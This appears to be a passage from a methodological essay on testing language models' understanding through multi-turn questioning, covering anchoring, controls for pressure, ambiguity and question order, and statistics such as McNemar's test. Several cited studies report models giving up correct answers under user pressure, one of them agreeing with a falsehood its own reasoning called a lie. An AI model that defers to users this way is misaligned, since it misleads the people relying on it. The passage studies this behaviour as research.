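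The fresh context also removes the rest of the conversation, so better answers here would not prove that authorship mattered. To separate these effects, a further version contains only the question about distance and the answer "one quarter", written as the model's own earlier reply, followed by a request to say whether the answer is right. The comparison version puts the same question and answer in the questioner's message and attributes the answer to a student. If the model defends the quarter only when it appears as its own reply, it is anchoring on its own answer. GPT-5.2's apology for Huang and colleagues' filler suggests that the test works even if the model did not write the reply.

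### Keeping the account that the probe is about

Deleting the history can remove what the examiner wants to test. At turn one, the model said that the tide depends on a difference in pull across the Earth. A good probe would ask how that fits with a tide that falls only to a quarter. In a fresh context without that explanation, the model may give a different account of the tides, perhaps a better one, and then answer questions about that. The examiner would learn that the model can explain tides, but not whether it could work out the consequences of its original account. Deleting the history can also hide a contradiction by removing one of the two conflicting statements.

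The examiner can avoid this by quoting the model's explanation word for word in the probe and leaving out the later replies. A summary is riskier, since whoever writes it may fill a gap in the original. If the explanation contains a mistake, the examiner should run one version of the probe with the mistake and one with only the mistaken sentence corrected.

Long replies may contain several claims, and it isn't always obvious which one caused the trouble. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) studies a similar problem in assistants that misread a user's wishes. A user might ask for flights "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant might search for flights before 6 p.m. Starting again would remove this error, but it would also discard everything the assistant had understood correctly, and the assistant might make the same mistake again.

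Their method lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is once the user has rejected a proposal. It then scores each of the assistant's earlier interpretations by the total probability of the possibilities that interpretation rules out. The method drops interpretations with high scores, checks those with middling scores with the user, and keeps the rest. On average, assistants using it needed 46 to 79% fewer additional turns to recover than those using the best alternative tested.

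An examiner usually knows the right answers and doesn't need to estimate probabilities, but the middle option is useful when a claim in the model's explanation is ambiguous. The examiner can put that claim to the model alone in several fresh contexts before deciding whether to edit it. If the model rejects the claim there, the examiner can correct it in the history and rerun the probe. If the model accepts it every time, the claim is part of the account being tested and should stay in the history.

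## Controlling for pressure, ambiguity and the order of the questions

The questioner's messages can cause the failures they are supposed to detect. In the tides example, the questioner asks at turn five whether the model's answer is right, and the model may treat this as an objection and change its answer. It may also misread a short follow-up and answer a different question. And if the questioner saves the hardest questions for the end, the score will fall even if the conversation itself doesn't degrade the model's performance.

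### Asking "are you sure?"

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured one form of it with the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and a simulated user then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

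All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, yet they ended up less accurate because they had more right answers to begin with. GPT-4, the best of them, started with about 88 right answers in 100. It changed 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so it lost about nine right answers and could gain at most three or four. The drop in accuracy also depended on the wording of the challenge. "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, and "Are you absolutely certain about that?" by only 7.

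Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test in the same year. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a user who objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," and a score that measures how often the model reverses a correct answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in many commercial assistants and traced it partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement.

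These models are old, but newer ones can also abandon correct answers when asked a question that offers no counterargument. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of its 20 correct answers after "Are you sure?", although this is a small sample.

Suggesting an answer in an objection changes the test. When Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added "I think the answer is" and a specific answer to an objection in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 14 to 50 points in three small open models. Part of the rise is unsurprising, since a model that drops its answer without a suggestion could switch to any of the others. But the questioner at turn four of the tides conversation suggested an answer by repeating "one quarter", so that message probably put more pressure on the model than a neutral question would have.

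### Seeing its own answer while hearing advice

When a model is challenged, both the objection and its own earlier answer can influence its reply. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked the open model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it the answer and accuracy rate of a fictitious second model. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced that answer with "xx".

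When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if it couldn't. Averaged over agreeing, opposing and missing advice, the rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. Showing the answer made no significant difference when the researchers attributed it to another model instead of to Gemma. This supports testing for anchoring by presenting the model's explanation as a student's.

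Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. If a model has confidence $p$ in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other, the model's confidence should become

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}.$$

With $p=0.8$ and $a=0.7$ this is 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the formula prescribes. In this example, Gemma's confidence would fall from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would switch. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, so the formula leaves the confidence unchanged. Yet if Gemma's confidence was below about 0.77, it usually switched even when the disagreement came from this adviser.

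The two tendencies partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when its answer was visible. A model that keeps its answer under questioning may therefore do so mainly because the answer is still in the history. If an experimenter removes the model's replies but leaves the questioner's objections, the model is still under pressure but can no longer see its earlier answers, and it may do worse for a reason unrelated to what it understands.

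GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and advice with a stated accuracy, so the percentages don't apply when an examiner objects to an explanation.

### Pressure that continues for many turns

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of a false belief and argues for it for up to 25 turns. One such user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight, when they actually detect metal. The researchers say a conversation collapsed if the model being tested asserted the false belief as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

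| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

The figures include between two and eight conversations per model in which the model failed to state the truth at turn one, before any pressure. They are also cumulative, so their rise does not show that pressure grows more effective as a conversation gets longer. After turn five, there were 75 conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra had not yet collapsed, and it collapsed in 20 of them (27%) over the next five turns. In the three blocks of five turns after that, it collapsed in 15%, 11% and 17% of the conversations that remained. The decline may only mean that the remaining questions were the ones the model was most confident about.

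In many of these collapses, the model still had the correct fact. Where the researchers could read the model's reasoning at the moment of collapse, the fact appeared in 83% of DeepSeek's cases and half of Claude Sonnet 5's. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie, but DeepSeek agreed anyway. An examiner with access to the reasoning should read it before concluding that a model gave way because it lacked the correct fact.

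Most interrogations put less pressure on the model than the simulated user did. The simulated user could choose from 24 tactics, and the model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal but only 22% of turns with plain disagreement.

### Challenging right and wrong answers equally

The user in SPINE is never right, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, counts every change between right and wrong answers after an objection as sycophancy, even when the model corrects a mistake. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this practice. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate was close to 58%, and *PARROT* (2025) notes that most of the changes were from wrong to right.

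An examiner can avoid both problems by challenging right and wrong answers equally often, in the same words, and comparing how often the model changes each. If the examiner challenged only wrong answers, every challenge would signal a mistake, and a model that changed its answer whenever it was asked "are you sure?" would seem able to find its own errors.

The comparison also needs a version without the challenge, because a model may change its answer whenever someone asks again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) built such a control for eleven recent models. They replayed each conversation with the challenge deleted and everything else the same, including the request to answer again.

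On problems that required tracking two counters through many steps, they found that similar-looking changes of answer could have very different causes. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. It had often redone the calculation. Its replies contained visible working 15% of the time when nobody objected, and 70 to 91% of the time under most of the polite challenges. Under the same fairly confident challenge, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and it switched 98% of the time when it wrote no working.

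An examiner testing whether a model can correct itself should let it work through the problem in writing before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how often a model corrects wrong answers, relative to how often it abandons right ones, depends on how much it may write before answering.

A model can change a wrong answer without correcting it. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model changed right answers to wrong ones in 42% and 43% of cases, but corrected wrong answers in only 12.5% and 14%. With four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer picks the right one only a third of the time. The examiner should therefore record both whether the answer changed and whether the new one is right.

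Models also tend to be less certain of their wrong answers. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral judgments, the effect of pressure was about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers already varied than on those it always answered the same way. A model that only defers to pressure could therefore change its wrong answers more often than its right ones and look as if it were correcting itself.

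Writing the earlier answer into the history solves part of this, because the examiner can then challenge both a right and a wrong answer to the same probe. Suppose the examiner writes "one eighth" into half of the histories and "one quarter" into the other half, and two models change the answer at the following rates.

| Model and answer in the history | Asked again | Challenged | Added by the challenge |
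|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, "one eighth" | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Model A, "one quarter" | 30% | 72% | 42 points |
| Model B, "one eighth" | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Model B, "one quarter" | 30% | 85% | 55 points |

When challenged, Model A changes its answer about as often when it is right as when it is wrong. The challenge helps Model B find the mistake. Both models change "one quarter" fairly often without a challenge because it isn't their usual answer, and the subtraction removes this drift. The set should also include probes that the model usually gets wrong. Otherwise, a return to the model's usual answer looks the same as a return to the correct one.

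One kind of challenge is not enough to rank models. In the moral judgments, an opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13, but a mild expression of doubt moved GPT-5 mini by 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 22. The form of the final question also matters, because models under pressure often shifted towards "no" whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. "Is that right?" is therefore a poor probe at turn five of the tides conversation, and it would be better to ask the model how the two tides compare.

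An examiner should also include some objections that give a real reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence. If a model keeps its answer after both "I don't think so" and the remark that the Earth's width matters, it is resisting objections regardless of their merit.

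### When the model answers a different question

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer another explanation for the losses in SHARDED. They argue that models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants, because people write short, incomplete follow-ups. A model may take such a follow-up as approval of its last guess when the user meant it as a correction.

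They divide the work into inferring the intent and executing the task. If $C$ is the conversation, $I$ a possible intent and $R$ a reply, then

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

A model that solves a task 95% of the time when it interprets the request correctly, but interprets it correctly only 60% of the time, will succeed about 57% of the time if every misinterpretation leads to a wrong answer. This calculation assumes that the rest of the conversation has no effect on the reply once the request is interpreted correctly. That is a strong assumption, because a model can interpret a question correctly and still reuse a wrong figure from its previous answer.

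To improve the first step, Liu and colleagues put a language model, the mediator, between the user and the model that answers. The mediator reads the conversation and writes a complete request, guided by rules that another model drew from pairs of failed conversations and successful single-message requests. They tested it on the Python, database, tool-call and maths tasks.

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
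|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(For GPT-5.2 in FULL, the paper prints an average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Clearer intent may not account for all of this large improvement. The model doing the task receives only the mediator's request, so the mediator removes the old replies along with the ambiguity. A better test would also send the rewritten request with the full history.

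The closest match to this is RECAP, in which Laban and colleagues restated all the shards at the end of an ordinary conversation. On the same four tasks, RECAP recovered about 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss, while the mediator recovered 61%. Restating the request clearly therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, and removing the old replies may provide some of the rest. The comparison is rough because RECAP also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong.

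Liu and colleagues also tested two forms of memory on GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised its score by 1.1 points and a system that stores and retrieves facts raised it by 2.9, which suggests that forgetting was a small part of the problem. By the last turn of SHARDED, the user has normally supplied every shard, and the mediator, itself a language model, recovers much of the intent from the same transcript. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that larger or better-trained models cannot close the gap because the necessary information is missing.

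Liu and colleagues misread a table by Laban and colleagues when they claim that performance degrades by about 60% in every model. The table's last column, which runs from 50.5 to 66.1, gives the percentage of performance each model kept, although the caption describes it as a drop. Dividing GPT-4o's SHARDED score by its FULL score on each task and averaging the results gives 57.9%, the figure printed in the table. The models therefore lost between 34% and 50%, or 39% on average. Liu and colleagues' own results also show losses well below 60%, from 36% for DeepSeek to 47% for GPT-5.2.

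Weak and strong models lost similar shares of their performance in the original experiment. But any cause common to all the models could produce that pattern, including a tendency to answer too early, so it is not specific evidence for misunderstood intent.

### Rewriting the probe

Suppose that, after discussing the tides caused by the Moon and the Sun, the questioner asks, "And how would they compare if it were twice as far away?" If "it" is the Moon, the Sun's tide would be nearly four times as large as the Moon's. If "it" is the Sun, the Moon's tide would be about 17 times as large as the Sun's. A model that gives the second answer may understand tides well, but a grader who expects the first will mark it wrong.

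The control for ambiguity is to rewrite each probe so that it is self-contained and compare three versions: the original wording after the real history, the rewritten wording after the same history, and the rewritten wording in a fresh context. If the model succeeds in 50%, 70% and 90% of runs respectively, unclear wording accounts for about 20 percentage points of the drop and the rest of the conversation for another 20.

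The person who rewrites the probes should not see the model's answers. They should clarify only what the questioner meant, such as by replacing "it" with "the Moon", without hinting at the mechanism. A second person can check that the two versions ask the same thing.

The examiner can also check how the model interprets the question by asking it to restate the question in a separate branch of the conversation. If the model takes "it" to mean the Sun, the examiner knows why the answer was wrong. The ordinary run is still needed, because restating a question may help a model answer it.

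### Why a score can fall without any degradation

A good human examiner adapts in two ways that lower later scores. After a correct answer, the examiner asks a harder question, and after a weak one, the examiner stays on the topic to find out how deep the problem goes.

The effect can be large even if all the questions are equally well written and the model never gets worse. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions on one topic correctly and 40% on another. The examiner picks the first topic at random, stays on a topic after a wrong answer and changes topic after a right one. The expected score is about 68% at turn one and 52% at turn two, then settles at about 56%. Someone who plotted these scores by turn might well blame the conversation for the drop, but it happens because the examiner spends more turns on the weaker topic.

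In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed more often when the questioner had more freedom to adapt. By turn five, it had collapsed in 50% of conversations where the simulated user had the full range of tactics. The rate was 33% when the user could choose from only four strategies but still wrote each message in response to the last reply. It was 20% with fixed messages taken from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the benchmark that supplied those strategies. Writing the messages live therefore probably added around 13 percentage points. The user's messages were objections rather than probes, and the experiment covered one model.

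### Fixing and rotating the questions

The simplest control is to give every model the same probes, written in advance. Laban and colleagues likewise split the same instructions into different numbers of shards, because instructions that naturally contain more shards are also more complex.

Even if the probes are fixed, asking them in the same order every time leaves the hard ones at the end. The examiner should therefore rotate the probes, while keeping the request for an explanation at turn one. With four self-contained probes, A to D, four orders are enough to put each probe in each position once.

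| | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the four orders, each probe appears once at every turn, so the average scores at turns two and five cover the same probes, and a difference between them can't come from the difficulty of the questions. Each probe also comes directly after every other probe exactly once. If the examiner instead made each new order by moving the first probe to the end, C would nearly always come directly after B and benefit from any clue B contained. The examiner has to run each order several times, since one run of each gives only four answers per turn.

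An examiner who already has an adaptive transcript can measure the difficulty of its questions afterwards by rewriting each one to be self-contained and asking it perhaps 20 times in fresh contexts. If the model answers the questions from turns two to six correctly in 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of these runs, most of a decline in accuracy over those turns is due to the questions getting harder. Difficulty should be measured on the model under test, because a question that people find hard may be easy for a model.

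Subtracting fresh-context scores is a weaker check than rotating the order of the questions. Pressure and earlier verdicts affect a model most on questions it is unsure about, so conversation may lower scores more on hard questions than on easy ones, whatever their position. A larger drop at turn six than at turn two could therefore still be due to harder questions at turn six.

When an adaptive examiner compares two models, each model gets questions chosen for its own weaknesses. Replaying one model's questions to the other is a useful check, but each model should get the other's questions.

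| | Questions chosen for Model A | Questions chosen for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 80% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% |

In this invented example, replaying only Model A's questions would make Model B look 20 points better, even though the models score the same over both sets of questions. The questions have to be self-contained here too, or Model B will receive objections to things that only Model A said.

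### What fixed questions miss

An examiner who uses only fixed questions can't follow up on an unexpected claim in the model's explanation, such as that the Sun's heat adds to the tide, or clear up an ambiguous answer. Many of the questions will also cover material the model handles well, and they may miss failures that only a persistent questioner would find, as the gap between 20% and 50% in Tang and colleagues' experiment suggests.

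The examiner can keep some of these advantages by questioning adaptively first and measuring afterwards. The examiner uses the adaptive conversations only to find promising probes, then rewrites them, finalises their wording and tests them in new runs. Answers from the adaptive conversations should not count towards the score, because the examiner chose the probes partly for the model's failures on them, and some of those failures will have happened by chance.

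## A complete protocol worked through with numbers

An examiner can learn more from the controls for length, earlier mistakes and question order by combining them in one experiment on the same probes. Suppose a model has explained 60 things, from why the tides rise to why sweating cools the body, and the examiner has written five self-contained probes for each explanation, 300 in all. This example and its results are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way on real data.

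### Four conditions

The model writes each explanation once, and the examiner reuses it in every condition. Otherwise, the model might do better in one condition only because it happened to explain the subject better there.

| Condition | What the model receives before the probe | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Its explanation, then the earlier probes and its replies | 120 (40%) |
| Corrected conversation | The same, with right answers in place of its wrong replies | 87 (29%) |
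| Filler | An unrelated conversation of the same length | 78 (26%) |
| Fresh context | Nothing | 66 (22%) |

In the last two conditions, the examiner's message quotes the explanation word for word and then asks the probe. The filler keeps each probe at its original turn, so a probe from turn four comes after three turns of filler. The corrected replies give the right answers without reasons.

Each explanation gets the same five kinds of probe, such as a new case or a changed condition, and the examiner varies their order. Because the number of probes is odd, it takes twice as many orders as probes, ten in this case, for each kind to follow every other equally often. Each order is used for six explanations. The grader should not know which experimental condition an answer came from.

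All 300 probes run in every condition, including those the model answered correctly in conversation, so lucky recoveries and unlucky losses tend to cancel.

### From 22% to 40%

The conversation adds 18 points to the failure rate, which the other two conditions divide into three steps:

$$40-22=(26-22)+(29-26)+(40-29)=4+3+11.$$

The filler accounts for 4 points, which estimate the effect of length. The corrected conversation adds 3 more, which could come from related text, the questioner's wording, or the distance between the explanation at turn one and the probe. The model's own wrong replies add the last 11, although this figure may be too high if the corrected answers also act as hints. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* uses this kind of subtraction with FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED.

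The size of each step depends on the order in which the examiner adds the causes. Suppose the examiner also tries a short history containing only the explanation and the model's wrong replies, and the failure rate is 30%.

| | Without the wrong replies | With the wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rest of the dialogue | 22% | 30% |
| With the rest of the dialogue | 29% | 40% |

The wrong replies now cause a loss of 8 points if the examiner adds them first and 11 if they come last. The rest of the dialogue, including its length, causes a loss of 7 points if added first and 10 if added last. Together they cause a loss 3 points larger than the sum of their separate effects, and those 3 points cannot be assigned to either cause alone. Averaging over the two orders gives 9.5 points for the wrong replies and 8.5 for everything else, but this split is only a convention, so it is better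 to report all four rates.

The small steps are also uncertain. Suppose 24 probes fail only with the filler and 12 fail only without it. The 95% interval for the 4-point step runs from about 0 to 8 points, which is only weak evidence that length had any effect. The 3-point step is probably even harder to distinguish from zero. Before seeing any results, the examiner should therefore choose the comparison between the conversation and the fresh context as the main one.

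### Comparing each probe with itself

The two failure rates don't show whether the same probes failed in both conditions. For that, the examiner needs a table of pairs.

| | Fails in fresh context | Passes in fresh context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in conversation | 54 | 66 | 120 |
| Passes in conversation | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Total | 66 | 234 | 300 |

(The two 66s are a coincidence. One counts the probes that fail only in conversation, and the other counts all the failures in fresh contexts.)

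Let $b=66$ be the number that fail only in conversation, $c=12$ the number that fail only in a fresh context, and $n=300$ the total. The difference between the failure rates is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{54}{300}=18\text{ points},$$

and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{68.28}}{300}\approx 2.75\text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 12.6 to 23.4 points. If the examiner had ignored the pairing, the interval would have run from 10.7 to 25.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it requires no extra questions.

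McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could produce such an imbalance between $b$ and $c$:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{54^2}{78}\approx 37.4.$$

If the conversation made no difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so 37.4 is very strong evidence of a difference, but it does not measure the difference's size. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* criticises the test for ignoring the pairs that agree, here the 54 probes that fail in both conditions and the 168 that pass in both. With 3,000 probes and the same 78 disagreements, the statistic would still be 37.4, but the difference would be only 1.8 points. The examiner should always report the difference and its interval alongside the statistic.

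These calculations also wrongly treat the 300 probes as independent. Each set of five shares an explanation and a conversation, so one early mistake can spoil several answers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* had the same problem because it compared patients' answers with their relatives' answers, and each pair answered many questions. It used a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and colleagues had adjusted for groups of related answers. To use that test here, the examiner counts, for each explanation, how many more probes fail in conversation than in fresh contexts.

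| Extra failures in conversation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 10 |

Let $d_k$ be the extra failures for explanation $k$. With five probes for every explanation, the adjusted statistic simplifies to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}=\frac{54^2}{166}\approx 17.6.$$

Miller's formula for grouped questions gives a standard error of

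$$\frac{1}{300}\sqrt{\sum_k(d_k-0.9)^2}\approx 3.6\text{ points},$$

where 0.9 is the average number of extra failures per explanation. The interval widens to between 10.9 and 25.1 points. The conclusion survives, but the result is about 30% less precise than it first seemed.

The correction can be much larger. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats six paraphrases of a question as one unit for the same reason, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An examiner who doesn't want to work with formulas can use the free Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). The library performs McNemar's test, estimates intervals by resampling whole groups, and can correct for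 making several comparisons at once.

### How many times to ask

A single run can't show whether the model always fails a probe or was unlucky. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters for current models. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, and had each model answer every question six times, each time in a fresh context. If a model gets a question right in $c$ of $n$ runs, the probability that $k$ runs picked from them are all right is

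$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that is right in five of six runs scores 83% on a single run, but 33% if four of those six runs, picked at random, must all be right.

The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four right answers to each of the four related questions, 16 in all, the average fell to 85.8%. The differences between models also grew under this strict rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the rule. On average across 18 models, about half of the shortfall under the strict rule came from questions the model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

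These rates can't be applied to explanations. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. But the experiment shows that a model can be inconsistent on easy questions even when no conversation precedes them.

Suppose the invented examiner runs every probe five times in fresh contexts.

| Failures in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
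|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of probes | 189 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The average failure rate over all 1,500 answers is still 22%, but only 12% of the probes fail every time, 20% fail in at least three runs, and 37% fail at least once. Each of these could be called "the failure rate", so the examiner has to use the same rule and the same number of runs in both conditions. Comparing the 40% from single conversations with the 12% that always fail would make the conversation seem to raise the failure rate by 28 points instead of 18. In the conversation condition, each run has to repeat all the turns after the saved explanation.

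The repeated runs also show how much disagreement to expect by chance. If the examiner picked two of the five fresh runs at random, about 18 probes would fail only in the first and about 18 only in the second. So the 12 probes that failed only in a fresh context don't suggest that the conversation helped the model with them.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, recommends this kind of comparison as a routine check, because two runs of an unchanged model should show no difference on average. Two runs of a small Qwen model were both right or both wrong on only 31 of 40 hard problems. A related check, on a method that should have left the model's output unchanged, revealed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like real effects.

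More runs make verdicts on individual probes more reliable but do much less for the precision of the average. Ignoring the grouping, the margin of error on the 22% is 4.7 percentage points with one run per probe, 4.0 with five and 3.8 with twenty. An examiner who wants a more precise average should add explanations instead. Even for a single probe, five runs leave some uncertainty. A model that answers a probe correctly half the time will fail all five runs only 3% of the time, but one that answers correctly 30% of the time will do so 17% of the time.

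Setting the temperature to 0 is no substitute for repeated runs. Miller warns that this can turn uncertainty about an answer into a fixed result. In the simplest case, the model always passes a yes-or-no probe that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always fails one that it would get right 40% of the time. The examiner would then see a clear pass and a clear failure, even though the model is almost equally unsure about both probes.

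### Why 22% is a ceiling

Allowing for sampling error, at most 22% of the model's answers failed because of shallow understanding. The true figure is probably lower, since a model can fail a probe in a fresh context for other reasons.

The probe itself may be faulty. Kelly and colleagues reviewed 251 sets of questions that had already passed a test on people, and dropped 115 for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. Questions written by software can be worse. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a model's explanation into yes-or-no follow-ups with expected answers. Even in the best version, only 45% of attempts received full marks from reviewers, while 30% produced no usable question and 25% produced a flawed one. A flawed question is more dangerous than a missing one because software can't easily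 detect it.

A sound probe may also test something besides the explanation, such as long division or an obscure fact. Some wrong answers are slips, which people make too. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, people working without calculators or other aids got 9% wrong, and the reviewers attributed all the errors to the people rather than to the questions.

The examiner can lower the ceiling by looking for these causes. Counting only the probes that fail in at least three of five fresh runs leaves 60 failures. A reviewer who doesn't know the results then checks all 300 probes and finds 24 faulty ones, 10 of them among the 60. Another 12 failures depend on a calculation or fact that the model also gets wrong when asked about it alone. That leaves 38 failures among the 276 sound probes, or 14%. The reviewer has to check the passed probes too, because checking only the failures would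 favor the model by removing the failures on faulty probes but keeping the passes.

The distribution of failures across the explanations is further evidence. If failures were independent, a 22% failure rate would leave about 17 of the 60 explanations without any. The table compares this with the first fresh run.

| Failures among the five probes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
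| Explanations, invented data | 34 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Explanations, if failures were independent | 17 | 24 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The failures are concentrated in fewer explanations than chance would produce. The model's poor grasp of certain subjects could cause this, but so could a mistake in the quoted explanation, since all five probes quote it. An examiner who misunderstood the subject and wrote five wrong reference answers could also cause it. The concentration widens the interval around the 22% to about 15% to 29%.

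Kelly and colleagues found that failures were much less concentrated. Gemini 4 Carbon met their strict standard on 80.5% of the sets, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were independent. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests separate slips more than a missing ability.

The 22% limits how many of the failures shallow understanding can explain. It doesn't limit how often the model's understanding is shallow, because a model can pass a probe by repeating a textbook answer or by guessing. If the probes are easy, a model may rarely fail them and still understand little.

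### A model that can only recite

The examiner can check whether the probes detect recitation by trying them on a model that is known to recite. Yu and colleagues used deliberately contaminated models for a similar purpose. The examiner can make such a model by training a small open model on explanations of imaginary mechanisms, which it can't have learned about elsewhere. *FictionalQA* (2025) shows that models trained repeatedly on invented documents can learn to complete them word for word, while completing almost none of those they had not trained on.

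Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, give an idea of what to expect. They trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on facts the models hardly knew. One fact might be that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that required linking two facts, such as which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

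The same models did far better when asked what two facts had in common, answering 77 to 98% of questions correctly. If a model has learned that the protein ALB carries each of two drugs, it can name the protein that carries both by repeating either fact. A probe is therefore poor at detecting recitation if its answer already appears in the explanation.

Suppose the reciter fails 60% of the probes in fresh contexts and 64% in conversation, while a copy that also trained on worked applications fails 25% in fresh contexts. The protocol has then detected the recitation, and neither the difficulty of the probes nor damage from the training can explain the reciter's high failure rate. If the reciter failed only 20%, it might have worked out the answers from the quoted explanation, as a student might in an open-book exam. The examiner would then need probes that go beyond the text, like the one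 about the planet's width, and should also run the probes without the quotation.

A more thorough check would train several models with different shares of worked applications and see whether the failure rate falls as the share rises. In the study of disposition drift, Kaplan similarly varied the share of harmful medical advice in a model's training. With reasoning switched on, a small Qwen model looked almost unaffected until the share exceeded three quarters, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. That experiment concerned behaviour rather than understanding, but it is a good reason to test the reciter with the same reasoning setting as the model under interrogation.

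The check can't convert failure rates into amounts of understanding. In the work on output quality, Kaplan included two damaged versions of a model and knew their losses from an earlier experiment. The measurements ranked them correctly but showed losses about twice as large as predicted, because the questions and settings had changed.

### Questions the model has mastered

The opposite check uses material that the model plainly understands, such as why a dropped cup falls or how to split a bill three ways. The examiner selects questions that the model answers correctly in 20 out of 20 fresh contexts, then measures its performance on them in new runs, because some questions will have passed the selection by luck.

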